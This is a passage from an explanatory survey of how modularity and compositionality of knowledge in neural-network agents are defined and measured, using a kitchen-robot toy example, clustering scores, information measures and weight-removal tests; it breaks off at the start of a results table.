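# Modularity and compositionality of learned knowledge in neural agents: what they mean and how they are measured

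## What it means for an agent's knowledge to be modular or compositional

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a program that plays a game or the controller of a robot arm. When a neural network controls the agent, the network's numerical settings store what the agent has learned. This knowledge is modular to the extent that separate parts of the network do separate jobs, so that an engineer could repair or remove one part and leave the rest working. It is compositional to the extent that the agent produces its behaviour by combining parts according to a rule that also works for combinations it never met in training. Knowledge often has both properties, but it can have either one without the other.

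A neural network consists of many simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and passes on a signal that depends on the sum. Training changes the weights in small steps that reduce the network's error on a set of examples. Some designers divide a network into blocks before training and give each block its own weights. A monolithic network has no such division, and all its weights are available for every task.

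An agent's policy is the learned function that maps what it observes, and any instruction it receives, to its next action. In reinforcement learning, the environment returns a numerical reward after each action, and the agent searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of agents that plan with long-lasting skills, gives the standard formal version, in which later rewards usually count for less. In imitation learning, the agent learns its policy by observing and copying one or more proficient agents, which *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) calls the expert. The simplest variant is behavioural cloning. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that this method treats the expert's recorded situations and actions as labelled data and fits a policy that predicts the action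 from the situation.

A policy that earns the full reward or copies the expert perfectly meets its training objective however it stores its knowledge. Good performance on the training tasks is therefore no evidence of modular storage, so an evaluator has to examine the network's internals or test the agent on tasks outside the training set.

### The old argument for parts

The arguments for expecting parts are older than modern neural networks. In 1962 Herbert Simon argued that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that their elements interact strongly within a subsystem and weakly across its border, much as heat spreads quickly within a room and slowly through the walls. Over a short time each subsystem runs almost independently, and over a long time it depends on the others only through their aggregate effect. Simon thought such systems were common because stable intermediate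 units survive disturbance and can join into larger ones. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) still cites this as a reason for the spread of modules in nature. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn made a related argument about thought. They observed that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", whereas someone who had memorised English from an enormous phrase book could easily know one sentence and not the other. They called this linkage between abilities systematicity, and inferred that the two thoughts must consist of the same parts. They also concluded that the mind's architecture is not a connectionist network, which is a network of simple units like the ones above. Both arguments start from finished systems, so they give a reason to look for parts in a trained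 network but don't establish whether training will produce them.

### A kitchen with nine commands

A hypothetical kitchen robot illustrates these distinctions. It receives two-word commands that pair one of three actions (wash, slice, fry) with one of three foods (carrot, potato, mushroom), giving nine possible commands. Its designers train it on seven and hold back "slice mushroom" and "fry carrot". Every word still appears in training, because the robot has sliced carrots and potatoes and has washed and fried mushrooms.

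Suppose a correct response consists of two numbers, the speed of the arm and the force of the grip. The action determines the speed, which is 10 centimetres a second for washing, 30 for slicing and 20 for frying. The food determines the force, which is 8 newtons for a carrot, 6 for a potato and 2 for a mushroom. The correct response to "slice mushroom" is a speed of 30 centimetres a second and a force of 2 newtons.

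Writers on modular networks often conflate four properties that we can tell apart in the kitchen example. Specialisation is the degree to which different parts serve different functions. Reuse means that the network uses the same part whenever a task requires a given function, instead of learning that function again. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) defines these two separately and treats both as matters of degree. The robot is specialised if it uses different weights for slicing and washing, and it reuses its knowledge if it uses the same weights to slice a carrot and a potato.

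According to Csordás and colleagues, specialisation in disjoint sets of weights prevents interference, because changing the weights for one function doesn't affect the others. Reuse saves data, because a shared part is trained on every example that involves its function. Reuse can also make the function work on a wider range of inputs. For example, if a network uses one multiplier for both a × b and (c + d) × e, the multiplier trains on larger numbers, because c + d reaches higher values than a does. The network can then compute a × b for larger numbers too.

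The third property is independent modifiability, which means that changing one part doesn't change how the others behave. Engineers value this property, and Salatiello lists replacing a module with an improved one and moving a module into a new system among the operations that modular design makes possible. Finally, composition means that the whole is built from its parts by a rule that also works for combinations the agent was never trained on. In the kitchen example, the agent's response to "slice mushroom" shows whether its knowledge is compositional.

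However, a claim of composition can easily be empty. Mendez and Eaton (2022), in *How to Reuse and Compose Knowledge for a Lifetime of Tasks*, write the solution to a task as a chain of smaller functions, and point out that any function can trivially be written this way. The claim gains content from the further assumption that one limited set of functions, F₁ to Fₖ, serves all the tasks the agent might meet. Six parts cover the nine kitchen commands, and with ten actions and ten foods, twenty parts would cover a hundred commands. Composition is attractive because the number of commands grows faster than the number of parts.

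### Three agents with the same training record

Three agents can respond correctly to all seven trained commands and still store their knowledge quite differently.

The routine agent works like a phrase book, with one neuron for each trained command. The neuron for "slice carrot" activates when those two words appear together, and it produces a speed of 30 and a grip of 8. Another neuron responds to "slice potato" with the same speed and a grip of 6. The command "slice mushroom" was not in training, so it activates no neuron. Yet the routine agent does very well when an evaluator removes parts, because removing the neuron for "slice carrot" disables only that command and leaves the other six working.

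The distinct-parts agent has six neurons, one for each word. The speed output takes input only from the three action neurons, with weights of 10, 30 and 20, and the grip output only from the three food neurons, with weights of 8, 6 and 2. Seven commands are enough to determine all six weights. The agent then produces the speed of 30 and grip of 2 for "slice mushroom" on its first attempt.

The spread-parts agent represents the same six parts as patterns across eight neurons. Slicing is (1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1), and carrot is (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1). The other four patterns also consist of 1s and −1s and begin with a 1. Multiplying any two of the six patterns entry by entry and adding up the products gives zero. For "slice carrot", the network adds the two patterns and gets (2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, −2, −2). The amount of slicing in that sum is measured by multiplying it entry by entry with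 the slicing pattern, adding up the products and dividing by eight. This gives 1, while the same calculation with the washing pattern gives 0. Output weights based on this calculation produce 30 and 8 for "slice carrot", and 30 and 2 for "slice mushroom". This agent behaves exactly like the distinct-parts agent on all nine commands.

Deleting a neuron affects the two agents differently. When an evaluator deletes the slicing neuron of the distinct-parts agent, the speed of slicing drops from 30 to 0, while washing, frying and every grip stay the same. The spread-parts agent has no slicing neuron. Its first neuron carries a signal of 2 in every command and feeds the speed output through a weight of (10 + 30 + 20) ÷ 8 = 7.5, so deleting it lowers the speed by 15 in all nine commands. The same calculation for the grip gives a loss of 4 newtons in every command. This agent still has parts, but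 they are directions in the space of possible activity. If the evaluator subtracts the whole slicing pattern from the activity for "slice carrot", the speed falls to 0 and the grip stays at 8. An evaluator who deleted only single neurons would miss these parts and conclude that the agent has none. A finding that a network lacks modules therefore always depends on the kind of part the evaluator looked for.

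Retraining also affects the agents differently. Suppose a new knife requires a slicing speed of 34, and the designers retrain each agent on "slice carrot" alone. The routine agent corrects that command but still slices potatoes at 30. In the distinct-parts agent, the weight for slicing rises to 34, which also corrects potatoes and mushrooms and changes nothing else. The spread-parts agent does worse because ordinary training changes each output weight in proportion to the signal passing through it, and here that signal mixes slicing with carrot. Half of the correction goes to slicing and half to carrot, so the robot now slices potatoes at 32, which is too slow, and washes carrots at 12 instead of 10.

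Six distinct neurons would leak in the same way if they all fed both outputs, so the spreading is not really the cause. The distinct-parts agent avoids the leak because its food neurons have no connection to the speed output. Retraining on all the old commands together would also fix the leak. Independent modifiability therefore depends on the wiring and the training procedure as well as on how the network represents its parts. Mendez and Eaton cite work in which the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm alone determined whether an agent could change one decision independently of the others.

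| Property | Routine agent | Distinct-parts agent | Spread-parts agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialisation | Yes, by command | Yes, by word | By pattern, not by neuron |
| Reuse | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independent modifiability | Yes, one command at a time | Yes | Only for changes confined to one pattern |
| Composition | No | Yes | Yes |

The spread-parts agent also bears on Fodor and Pylyshyn's stronger conclusion, because its abilities are systematic even though it is a plain network with no neuron for any word. Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipated such cases and replied that a network of this kind may simply implement a system of symbols and rules. They may be right, but the label matters little to an evaluator, because the tests for composition are the same either way.

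### Four conditions on a module

What would make a piece of a network count as a module at all? Béna and Goodman (2024), in *Dynamics of Specialization in Neural Modules under Resource Constraints*, list four conditions, adapted from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of mental modules:

1. Sub-function: the module carries out only part of a more complex overall function.
2. Domain specificity: it responds to, and operates on, only specific types of input.
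3. Separate modifiability: damage to one module does not affect how another works.
4. Information encapsulation: it has restricted access to information outside its own state.

The food neurons of the distinct-parts agent meet all four conditions. They set the grip but not the speed, they respond only to food words, they still work after the action neurons are lost, and they receive no information about the action. The third condition is narrower than independent modifiability as defined above, because it concerns damage and not further learning.

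Meeting every condition is not always desirable. Suppose a potato needed a looser grip in a hot pan than while being cut. The part of the network that sets the grip would then need information about the current action, so an agent that handled potatoes well would have to break encapsulation. Whether a network should be modular depends on whether its task can be divided into independent parts.

The conditions describe functional modularity, in which different functions depend on separable parts, so that one function can fail while the others keep working. Structural modularity means that a network's units form groups with dense connections within them and sparse connections between them. Structural modularity does not guarantee functional modularity, and a toy example is enough to show this. Béna and Goodman built small networks from two densely connected halves, gave each half a picture of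 a different digit, and varied the number of connections between the halves. On a standard index of structural modularity, which could not exceed 0.5 for these networks, a network could score above 0.4 and still be only weakly specialised. Specialisation rose sharply only when the halves had almost no connections between them.

Nothing on the list concerns recombination. Béna and Goodman explicitly set that ability aside and add that networks with specialised modules do not always use those modules compositionally. The routine agent is an extreme case because its seven parts are specialised and separable, but it cannot combine any of them.

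### Reuse without composition, and composition without reuse

Csordás and colleagues warn against inferring composition from reuse, or reuse from composition. For example, a robot may use one part for all its slicing and still fail to slice a mushroom if it has never sliced one before.

Suppose an agent has one part for slicing, one for mushrooms and so on, and a switchboard that has learned seven separate entries, each turning on the right parts for one trained command. Slicing a carrot and slicing a potato use the same slicing part, so reuse is complete. But the switchboard has no entry for "slice mushroom", so that command turns on neither part, even though the agent has both. The agent lacks a general rule for connecting an instruction to the corresponding parts.

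In the converse case, the robot has two arms, each with its own copy of all six parts and its own general rule for combining them. Either arm slices a mushroom correctly at the first attempt, but the robot has learned slicing twice, so correcting the left arm does not correct the right. Experiments that search for the weights behind each function have found this duplication in standard networks, which learned two separate copies of addition when the numbers arrived through different inputs.

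Evaluating both properties therefore requires two tests. Overlap between the weights used for carrots and for potatoes is evidence of reuse, but the agent must be tested on a new combination to show that its rule for combining is general.

### Composing policies in time, by function and by logic

So far, "combining parts" has meant that an action part and a food part work together on one command. In the literature on agents, "composition" has at least two other meanings, and success at one kind of composition is weak evidence of success at the others.

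The most common form of composition in reinforcement learning is temporal, where the agent runs one skill after another. Researchers usually model such a skill as an option, which *Discovering Temporal Structure* defines as a policy, a rule for where the skill may start, and a function that gives the probability of stopping in each state. For example, a "wash carrot" option might start whenever a carrot lies on the counter and stop when the carrot is clean. A higher-level policy then picks the next option.

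Such skills shorten the agent's search, but a fixed set of them can exclude the best behaviour. For example, a ready-made skill for opening doors may fail on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. Discovering good skills can also take more data and computation than solving the problem without them, so it tends to be worthwhile only when many later tasks use the same skills.

An agent that stores each skill as a separate routine can still compose skills in time. If it has one routine for washing carrots and another for slicing them, a scheduler could run the two in sequence even if the agent was never trained on that sequence. An agent that chains familiar skills in new orders may therefore still store each skill whole, rather than build it from parts it shares with other skills.

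*Robotic Manipulation Datasets for Offline Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, Mendez-Mendez and colleagues, 2023) describes functional composition as a chain of computations in which each module uses the output of others, as functions do in a computer program. Several modules contribute to each action, whereas only one option is active at a time. The distinct-parts and spread-parts agents both compose in this sense.

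The two forms also transfer differently. Mendez and Eaton compare two ways of dividing a policy that makes a robot arm pick up a can and put it down. Dividing it by time yields skills such as grasping, lifting and placing, which transfer to a new task with the same arm, such as placing the can on a shelf. Dividing it by function yields stages such as detecting where to grasp, planning a path and driving the motors, some of which transfer to the same task with a different arm. An agent can use both divisions, with each skill made of functional modules.

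Logical composition joins goals with "and", "or" and "not". In *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020) defined these operations exactly for tasks that share an environment and differ only in which end states give a high reward. "And" takes the lower of the two tasks' rewards at each end state, and "or" takes the higher. "Not" subtracts a task's reward from the sum of the highest and lowest possible rewards. They proved that applying the same operations to value functions, which record expected total reward, gives the optimal policy for the new goal without further learning.

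The proof needs value functions that store more information than usual. Suppose the robot can finish a sliced carrot in 2 steps, a fried potato in 3 or a sliced potato in 8. Each step gives a reward of −0.1, a wanted dish gives 1 and an unwanted dish gives 0. The table shows the value of heading for each dish under two goals and under two ways of combining them.

| Goal | Sliced carrot | Fried potato | Sliced potato |
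|---|---|---|---|
| Something sliced | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Something with potato | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Both, by the lower value | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Both, by the average | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Taking the lower value correctly sends the robot to the sliced potato, while averaging, which earlier work used as an approximation to "and", sends it to the carrot. An ordinary value function would keep only the best entry for each goal, 0.8 and 0.7, and neither contains any information about the sliced potato. The extended value function of Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore keeps a separate entry for every possible end state.

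Their proof assumes a deterministic world, where the outcome of every action is certain. Under the same assumption, Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026) prove in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* that each end state has only two possible entries, one for when the agent wants it and one for when it does not. For the sliced carrot these are 0.8 and −0.2. Two value functions are therefore enough for every logical combination, so the original method's larger set of base tasks, which grows with the logarithm of the number of goals, is redundant.

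This simplicity can disappear when outcomes are random. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof give a counterexample in which the number of policies to account for grows exponentially with the number of goals. This happens because, if a risky move leads by chance to either of two acceptable dishes, its value to an agent that would accept both cannot be calculated from its value to agents that want just one. In the original experiments, however, Nangue Tasse and colleagues found policies identical or very close to optimal even with some randomness. The results are compatible, since the counterexample is a worst case and the experiments cover a handful of favourable cases, but the exact guarantee holds only without randomness.

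Logical composition also happens outside the network, where a fixed formula combines finished value functions. Each value function could come from a monolithic network with no identifiable parts, so the formula alone may explain why an agent handles "sliced and made of potato" correctly. Mendez and Eaton draw a similar contrast between logical methods, which combine solutions to entire problems, and functional composition, which divides the policy itself.

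### Which test checks which claim

Mendez and Eaton observed in 2022 that the field had no agreed procedure for judging compositional solutions, and attributed this partly to the lack of precise definitions. It is sensible to decide which claim is being tested before choosing a measure. Two of the claims below concern networks with built-in modules, where a router sets how much each module contributes to an output. These networks can fail through collapse, in which some modules go unused while others do several jobs.

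| Claim | Kind of test |
|---|---|
| The wiring falls into groups | Group the units by their connections and compare the result with randomly rewired networks |
| Different functions depend on different parts | Remove each part in turn and look for a double dissociation: losing part A harms slicing but not washing, and losing part B harms washing but not slicing |
| One part serves every use of a function | Find the weights needed to slice carrots, remove them and try slicing potatoes |
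| Built-in modules divide the work without collapse | Record which modules the router uses for which inputs, and what each module contributes |
| Internal representations consist of reusable parts | Predict the activity for a pair from the activity for its members, using formal measures of fit |
| One decision can change alone | Retrain the speed of slicing and measure every other response |
| The agent recombines what it knows | Test "slice mushroom" and "fry carrot" after training on the other seven commands |
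| A modular agent generalises better than a monolithic one | Train both on the same data with comparable size and tuning, then compare them on held-out combinations |

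## Finding groups of units in a trained network

Before evaluators can remove or retrain a part of a network, they need to identify its parts. A monolithic network has no predefined parts, so evaluators have to propose candidate modules by grouping its units. The usual methods group units either by how they are connected or by how they behave.

### Scoring a division of the wiring

To look for groups of units based on their connections, the evaluator represents the network as a graph, a set of points joined by edges. Each unit becomes a point and each connection becomes an edge, whose strength is the absolute value of the connection's weight.

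It might seem enough to find the division that cuts the fewest edges. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks* (2006), explains why this fails. Putting every unit into one group cuts no edges at all, and if the evaluator forbids that answer, splitting off a single unit is often the next cheapest. A good division cuts fewer edges than chance would lead us to expect. The modularity score Q measures this difference:

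Q = sum over groups of [e/m − (d/2m)²]

Here m is the number of edges in the graph, e is the number inside the group, and d is the number of edge ends attached to the group's units. The squared term is the share of edges that would fall inside the group if someone cut every edge in half and rejoined the ends at random.

For example, six units might form two triangles joined by one edge. This graph has 7 edges and therefore 14 edge ends. Each triangle contains 3 edges and 7 edge ends, so dividing the graph into the two triangles gives Q = 2 × (3/7 − (7/14)²) = 5/14, or about 0.36. Separating one unit that isn't on the joining edge from the other five gives a Q of about −0.04, which is worse than chance. Leaving the graph undivided gives exactly 0, so a search for the highest Q can show that no good division exists.

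*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) used a different score, the normalised cut. To calculate it, divide the strength of the edges leaving each group by the total strength of the edge ends attached to that group, then add up the results. Each triangle has one outgoing edge and 7 edge ends, so the normalised cut is 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.29. A low score means the groups are well separated.

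| Division of the two triangles | Edges cut | Q | Normalised cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| One triangle against the other | 1 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| One outer corner against the rest | 2 | −0.04 | 1.17 |
| No division | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows a practical difference between the scores. The normalised cut is lowest when there is one group, so the evaluator has to fix the number of groups in advance, whereas a search for the highest Q also determines that number.

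A large network can be divided in too many ways to try them all, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering. This method gives each unit a few numbers, with similar numbers for strongly connected units, and then groups units whose numbers are close together. The numbers come from the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the edge strengths. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that is only rescaled when multiplied by the matrix. In the example, the useful eigenvector has the value 1 for the two outer corners of one triangle and 0.59 for the unit at its end of the joining edge. The corresponding values in the other triangle are −1, −1 and −0.59, so the two groups are easy to separate.

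### What would a shuffled network score?

A network can have a low normalised cut just because it has a few large weights and many small ones. To rule this out, Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer, usually 50 times per network, and scored the shuffled copies. Each copy has the same weights as the original in a different arrangement, so the original's score is evidence of structure only if it is lower than the copies' scores.

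In one experiment, small digit classifiers were trained with an added penalty that favours divisible wiring. The penalty reduced their average normalised cut from 10.02 to 8.93, where a lower value means a more divisible network. However, copies of the penalised networks with their weights shuffled averaged 8.14, so the trained arrangement was less divisible than a random one. The penalty had changed the sizes of the weights. The penalised networks were more divisible than their shuffled copies, on average, only when training also included pruning, which deletes small weights.

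In most of the other experiments, the trained networks had some structure. Filan and colleagues trained digit classifiers, pruned 90% of the weights and divided each network into four groups. The average score was 2.00, compared with 2.04 for shuffled copies, and seven of the ten networks scored lower than all 320 of their copies. With dropout, a training method that switches off random units at each step, the average fell to 1.84 and all ten networks scored lower than every one of their copies. Large image classifiers trained by other researchers also reliably scored lower than their shuffled copies.

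These differences are statistically clear but small. Dividing the normalised cut by the number of groups gives roughly the share of a group's connection strength that leads outside the group. That share was 50% without dropout and 46% with it, compared with 51% after shuffling. Groups with about half their connection strength leading outside are much less separate than the two triangles. When Filan and colleagues looked for two groups instead of four, no network was significantly more divisible than its shuffled copies.

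There is some evidence that the groups reflect the task. Filan and colleagues trained networks on images of two digits side by side. In one version the two digits were always the same, and in the other they were unrelated and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. A network can process each half of the image separately when the digits are unrelated. Networks trained on unrelated digits were more divisible than those trained on identical digits when measured relative to their shuffled copies, but not in absolute terms.

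All of these networks classified images. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) applies the approach to the policies of reinforcement learning agents. It reports that penalising connections between distant units during training encourages modules to form in the policy network. An extended version of the Louvain algorithm, a standard method for finding groups with a high Q, then detects the modules automatically.

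### Grouping units by what they respond to or what they affect

An evaluator can also ignore the wiring and group units that behave alike, either in what they respond to or in what they affect. These two criteria can produce different groups. Suppose a kitchen robot has four units. Two respond to the heat of the pan and two to the wetness of the food, and heat and wetness vary independently. One heat unit and one wetness unit control the arm's speed, while the other two control the grip. Grouping the units by what they respond to puts the two heat units together, while grouping them by what they affect puts each heat unit with a wetness unit. Each division is perfect by its own standard, with a Q of 0.5.

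Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, tested whether this happens in practice. They called the two kinds of similarity upstream and downstream. Two units are similar upstream if their activity varies together across inputs, or if the same small changes to an input affect both. They are similar downstream if they affect the same outputs, or if the effect of one unit on the training error depends on the activity of the other. Each of these four measures was computed with and without a correction for scale, giving eight in total. The researchers applied all eight to 249 trained digit classifiers, treated the similarity between two units as the strength of the edge between them, and searched for the division of units with the highest Q.

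The upstream measures usually agreed with each other, as did the downstream ones, but the two families unexpectedly showed little agreement. Untrained networks showed the same split, and training reduced it only slightly. An evaluator therefore has to choose the kind of similarity that fits the claim. Upstream groups suit claims about how a network represents its surroundings, while downstream groups suit claims about which parts produce which behaviour and are the more natural candidates for a removal test.

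Lange and colleagues also expected dropout to lower Q by spreading each function over many units, but it raised Q more than any other method they tried and hardly changed the number of groups. They attribute this to dropout making units within a group behave almost identically, perhaps so that one can replace another that is switched off. A high Q may therefore reflect redundancy rather than a division of labour.

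### When does modular wiring lead to specialised function?

Béna and Goodman's experiments, described above, showed that a network with a high Q can still be only weakly specialised. The task helps explain why. Each half of the network saw one digit, and the network had to report one of the two, depending on whether they had the same parity. The halves could divide this work almost completely, because each needed to tell the other only whether its own digit was odd or even, which is one bit.

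If p is the fraction of possible connections between the halves that exist, then Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)). Each half had 25 units, so 625 connections were possible in each direction. At a Q of 0.4, p is 1/9, so about 69 of those connections remained, which is a lot for a task that needs one bit. With a single connection in each direction, Q is 0.498. Almost all of the change in specialisation therefore falls within the last fifth of the scale, where Q is a poor guide to it.

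Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. They trained a separate classifier to identify each digit from one half's activity, measured the loss after removing one half, and tested how strongly each half's activity depended on each digit. All three measures showed the same trend, so the weak specialisation was probably not an artefact of one measure.

The two halves of the network specialised only when the digits varied independently. When the digits were often equal, a half that had information about one also had a lot of information about the other. Specialisation was also stronger when resources were scarce. When both halves received both digits, they specialised mainly if each was too small to recognise both. A shared output layer encouraged specialisation, while separate outputs that competed to give the answer often led to one half determining all the answers. Scarcity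 also reduced accuracy, to only about 60% with the fewest connections between the halves.

Specialisation also changed while a network processed a single input. It dropped as soon as the halves began to exchange a lot of information, and with noisy images it kept falling as they exchanged more. An agent with memory could therefore look specialised at one time step but not the next, so an evaluator should measure specialisation at several.

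### Measuring the flow of information

A more basic objection is that neither score was designed for neural networks. Q comes from the study of social and biological networks and the normalised cut from image segmentation, and no property of neural networks gives a reason to prefer them to other scores. Turning weights into edge strengths discards the biases, the constants that units add to their inputs, even though a bias can determine whether a unit ever activates. Two strong connections can also cancel each other out, in which case they add to the score but carry no signal.

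Even the choice of measurement units can change Q. The distinct-parts agent from the kitchen example has output weights of 10, 30 and 20 for speed and 8, 6 and 2 for grip, with no connection between the two sets. For these weights alone, Q is 0.33. If we express speed in metres per second, the first three weights become 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, and Q drops to 0.07, although the robot behaves exactly as before. The normalised cut doesn't have this problem, since it is 0 in both cases.

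One proposed replacement measures how much information passes between units. The starting point is mutual information, the number of bits that the activity of one unit reveals about the activity of another:

I(B; C) = sum over b and c of P(b, c) × log₂[P(b, c) / (P(b) P(c))]

Suppose the pan is hot half of the time, and units B and C each read its temperature and switch on when it is hot. They always agree, so their mutual information is 1 bit, but neither sends a signal to the other. Mutual information alone cannot distinguish this case from one in which C copies B.

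An intervention can show whether C reads the pan or copies B. The evaluator switches B on or off by tossing a coin, regardless of the pan, and records what C does. The result is 0 bits if C reads the pan, because its activity is then unrelated to the coin, and 1 bit if C copies B. In general, the evaluator sets B to values drawn from its usual distribution and replaces the observed probabilities in the formula with those measured under intervention. They could then look for the division of the network with the least information passing between the parts, and compare that amount with the average over other divisions.

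The measure is incomplete as proposed because it leaves open how to compare small groups with large ones, which exchange more information simply because of their size. Checking every possible division is also impractical, since a layer of 64 units can be divided into two groups in about 9 × 10¹⁸ ways. An evaluator would have to sample the divisions or use a faster score to narrow the search.

Ordinary mutual information, measured without interventions, is already practical as a training penalty. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization* (Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti, 2025) divided a network of 40 units into two equal groups and trained it to remember two on/off signals. A second network estimated the mutual information between the groups, and training pushed that estimate down. Over 20 runs, modularity Q averaged 0.30 when calculated from correlations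 in activity, but only 0.11 when calculated from the weights. In the runs where the weights did become modular, activity separated first.

No clear modular wiring appeared in half of the runs. In one of these, Tomoda and colleagues found that one group handled both signals while the other produced mostly noise. Noise shares little information with anything, so the penalty was low even though the groups had not divided the work. On another task, in which the network had to separate two mixed signals, removing a penalty on large weights cut the Q of the wiring from 0.09 to 0.01 but left the Q of the activity at about 0.38. A low Q for the wiring therefore does not rule out functional groups. This result is nearly the reverse of what Béna and Goodman found, which was modular wiring with little specialisation.

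### Modular wiring from Poisson noise

The methods so far look for groups that training may or may not have produced. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, asked what would make training produce them. They started from the fact that biological neurons' signals vary more from moment to moment when the neurons are more active. Poisson noise has this property because its variance is proportional to the average activity.

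Qian and colleagues trained a fully connected network with four inputs and four outputs, in which each output was a different function of just one input. The task therefore had four independent parts, but the network could also solve it by mixing the inputs and separating them later. Training produced mixed solutions when there was no noise or when the noise had a constant size. When the noise grew with activity, the wiring separated into four groups.

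A short calculation suggests why the type of noise matters. If a unit has activity h and its noise has variance proportional to |h|^α, then a connection of weight w adds an expected squared error proportional to w²|h|^α. When α is 0, the noise is constant and the total error depends only on the sum of the squared weights. Mixing the inputs need not raise that sum, so minimizing the error doesn't favor separating them. When α is 1 (Poisson noise) or 2, a connection of the same weight adds more error if its unit is more active. A mixed solution also relies on unwanted signals cancelling exactly, which noise prevents.

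The researchers then dropped the noise and added the sum of w²|h|^α to the training objective as a penalty, or regulariser. This also produced modular wiring, but the effect depended on the type of unit and was much weaker in units whose output levels off for large inputs.

Dropout is also noise of this kind, because its variance grows with the square of the activity, and it produced modular wiring on this task. This fits the lower normalised cuts that Filan and colleagues found with dropout, whereas Lange and colleagues attributed the higher Q to redundant copies. Both explanations may be right, since the four-function task has a known division for the groups to match and recognising a single digit has no obvious one.

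The regulariser needs a lot of data. To learn that an output does not depend on an input, the network needs training examples that lie close together, and the number of examples needed to fill the input space grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If each input's range is divided into five intervals, two inputs give 25 cells to fill and four give 625. The experiments showed the same exponential growth.

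Qian and colleagues therefore tested separately how much modular wiring helps a network that already has it. They built the wiring in by hand, giving each of two inputs its own block of units before a shared block combined the results. They compared this network with a fully connected one and with a bottleneck network, which had the same narrowing shape as the modular network but mixed the inputs in its first layer. The target was a bell-shaped function of the two inputs, exp(−2(x₁² + x₂²)). They trained all three networks only on points where the inputs had the same sign and tested them on points where the signs differed. Every value of each input appeared in training, so only the combinations were new, as when the kitchen robot is asked to slice a mushroom.

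In typical runs, the modular network was as accurate on the untrained region as on the training region. The other two networks learned the training region but made much larger errors outside it. The bottleneck network's failure suggests that separate processing, not the narrow shape, made the difference. The same pattern appeared with randomly generated wave functions and scattered untrained regions.

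This is good evidence that the right division helps, but the researchers supplied that division, so the experiment does not show that networks trained with the regulariser would generalise equally well. The modular network also failed in about two or three of 20 runs, and the reported averages over 20 runs leave out the five best and five worst.

The failures match a solution in which each block computes x² with the sign of x attached and the shared block ignores the sign of the total. This gives the right answer when the inputs have the same sign, but when the signs differ, the squares subtract instead of adding. At x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = −0.6, the correct output is 0.24, but the simplest version of this solution gives 1. This solution and the correct one both fit the training data perfectly and use the same modular wiring, so neither the data nor the wiring determines which one the network learns.

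## Testing the parts by removing them

Grouping units by their wiring or behaviour identifies candidate modules but doesn't show that each one does a separate job. To check this, an evaluator can remove part of the network and measure which abilities decline. Neuropsychologists reason the same way about patients with brain injuries.

A single removal is weak evidence that the removed part is a module. Suppose an evaluator removes some of the kitchen robot's neurons, and the robot can no longer slice but still washes normally. Those neurons may be the slicing module, or slicing may simply be harder than washing, so that almost any damage would affect it first. Evaluators therefore look for a second removal that stops the washing but not the slicing, because a difference in difficulty can't explain both results. This pair of results is called a double dissociation.

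### Learning which weights a function needs

A network has far too many sets of weights for an evaluator to try removing each one. Csordás and colleagues developed a way to search for the set behind a given function. They search among weights rather than units because two functions can send signals through the same unit while using different weights to compute those signals. The method has five steps:

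1. Train the network on the whole task, then freeze its weights.
2. Choose a subtask, such as the addition problems in a mixture of addition and multiplication.
3. Learn a binary mask that marks each weight as needed (1) or not needed (0) for the subtask.
4. Keep only the marked weights and test the network on both subtasks.
5. Invert the mask, so that only the unmarked weights remain, and test both subtasks again.

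To learn the mask, the method gives each weight i an adjustable score lᵢ and keeps that weight with probability 1/(1 + e^(−lᵢ)), which starts at 0.9. Each training step draws random masks from these probabilities, runs the masked network on the subtask, and adjusts the scores to reduce the network's error plus a penalty, α × (sum of all lᵢ). The penalty pushes every score down, so a weight's probability stays high only if the subtask depends on it. The choice to keep or delete a weight has no useful gradient, so training uses the gradient of a smooth approximation. The final mask contains the weights whose probability is above one half. The mask can only keep or delete weights, because rescaling them might change the function the network performs.

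In the last two steps, keeping only the marked weights shows whether they are sufficient for the subtask, and removing them shows whether the rest of the network can perform it without them.

Csordás and colleagues also measure the overlap between masks in two ways. Intersection over union divides the number of weights in both masks by the number in at least one. Intersection over minimum divides the number in both by the size of the smaller mask. If addition needs 100 weights, multiplication needs 380 and 80 serve both, the first measure gives 80/400 = 0.2 and the second gives 80/100 = 0.8. The first value is low because the masks differ so much in size, while the second shows that most of the addition weights also serve multiplication. Since nobody knows how much overlap to expect, the researchers rely mainly on the changes in accuracy.

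### Two operations, and one operation twice

In one experiment, networks added or multiplied two-digit numbers and output the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output units, and an extra input indicated which one to perform. These shared connections favour shared weights, so separate weights would be evidence of specialisation. In a second experiment, the networks computed a + b and c + d, with separate input and output units for each sum. One adder could compute both sums, so this experiment tests whether the networks reuse the same weights for both.

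The table gives average accuracies for a feedforward network, which passes signals once from input to output, and an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes its input over several steps. Each cell shows the percentage correct on function A, then on function B. Random guessing would give about 1%.

| Network | Functions A and B | Only A's weights | Without A's weights | Only B's weights | Without B's weights |
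|---|---|---|---|---|---|
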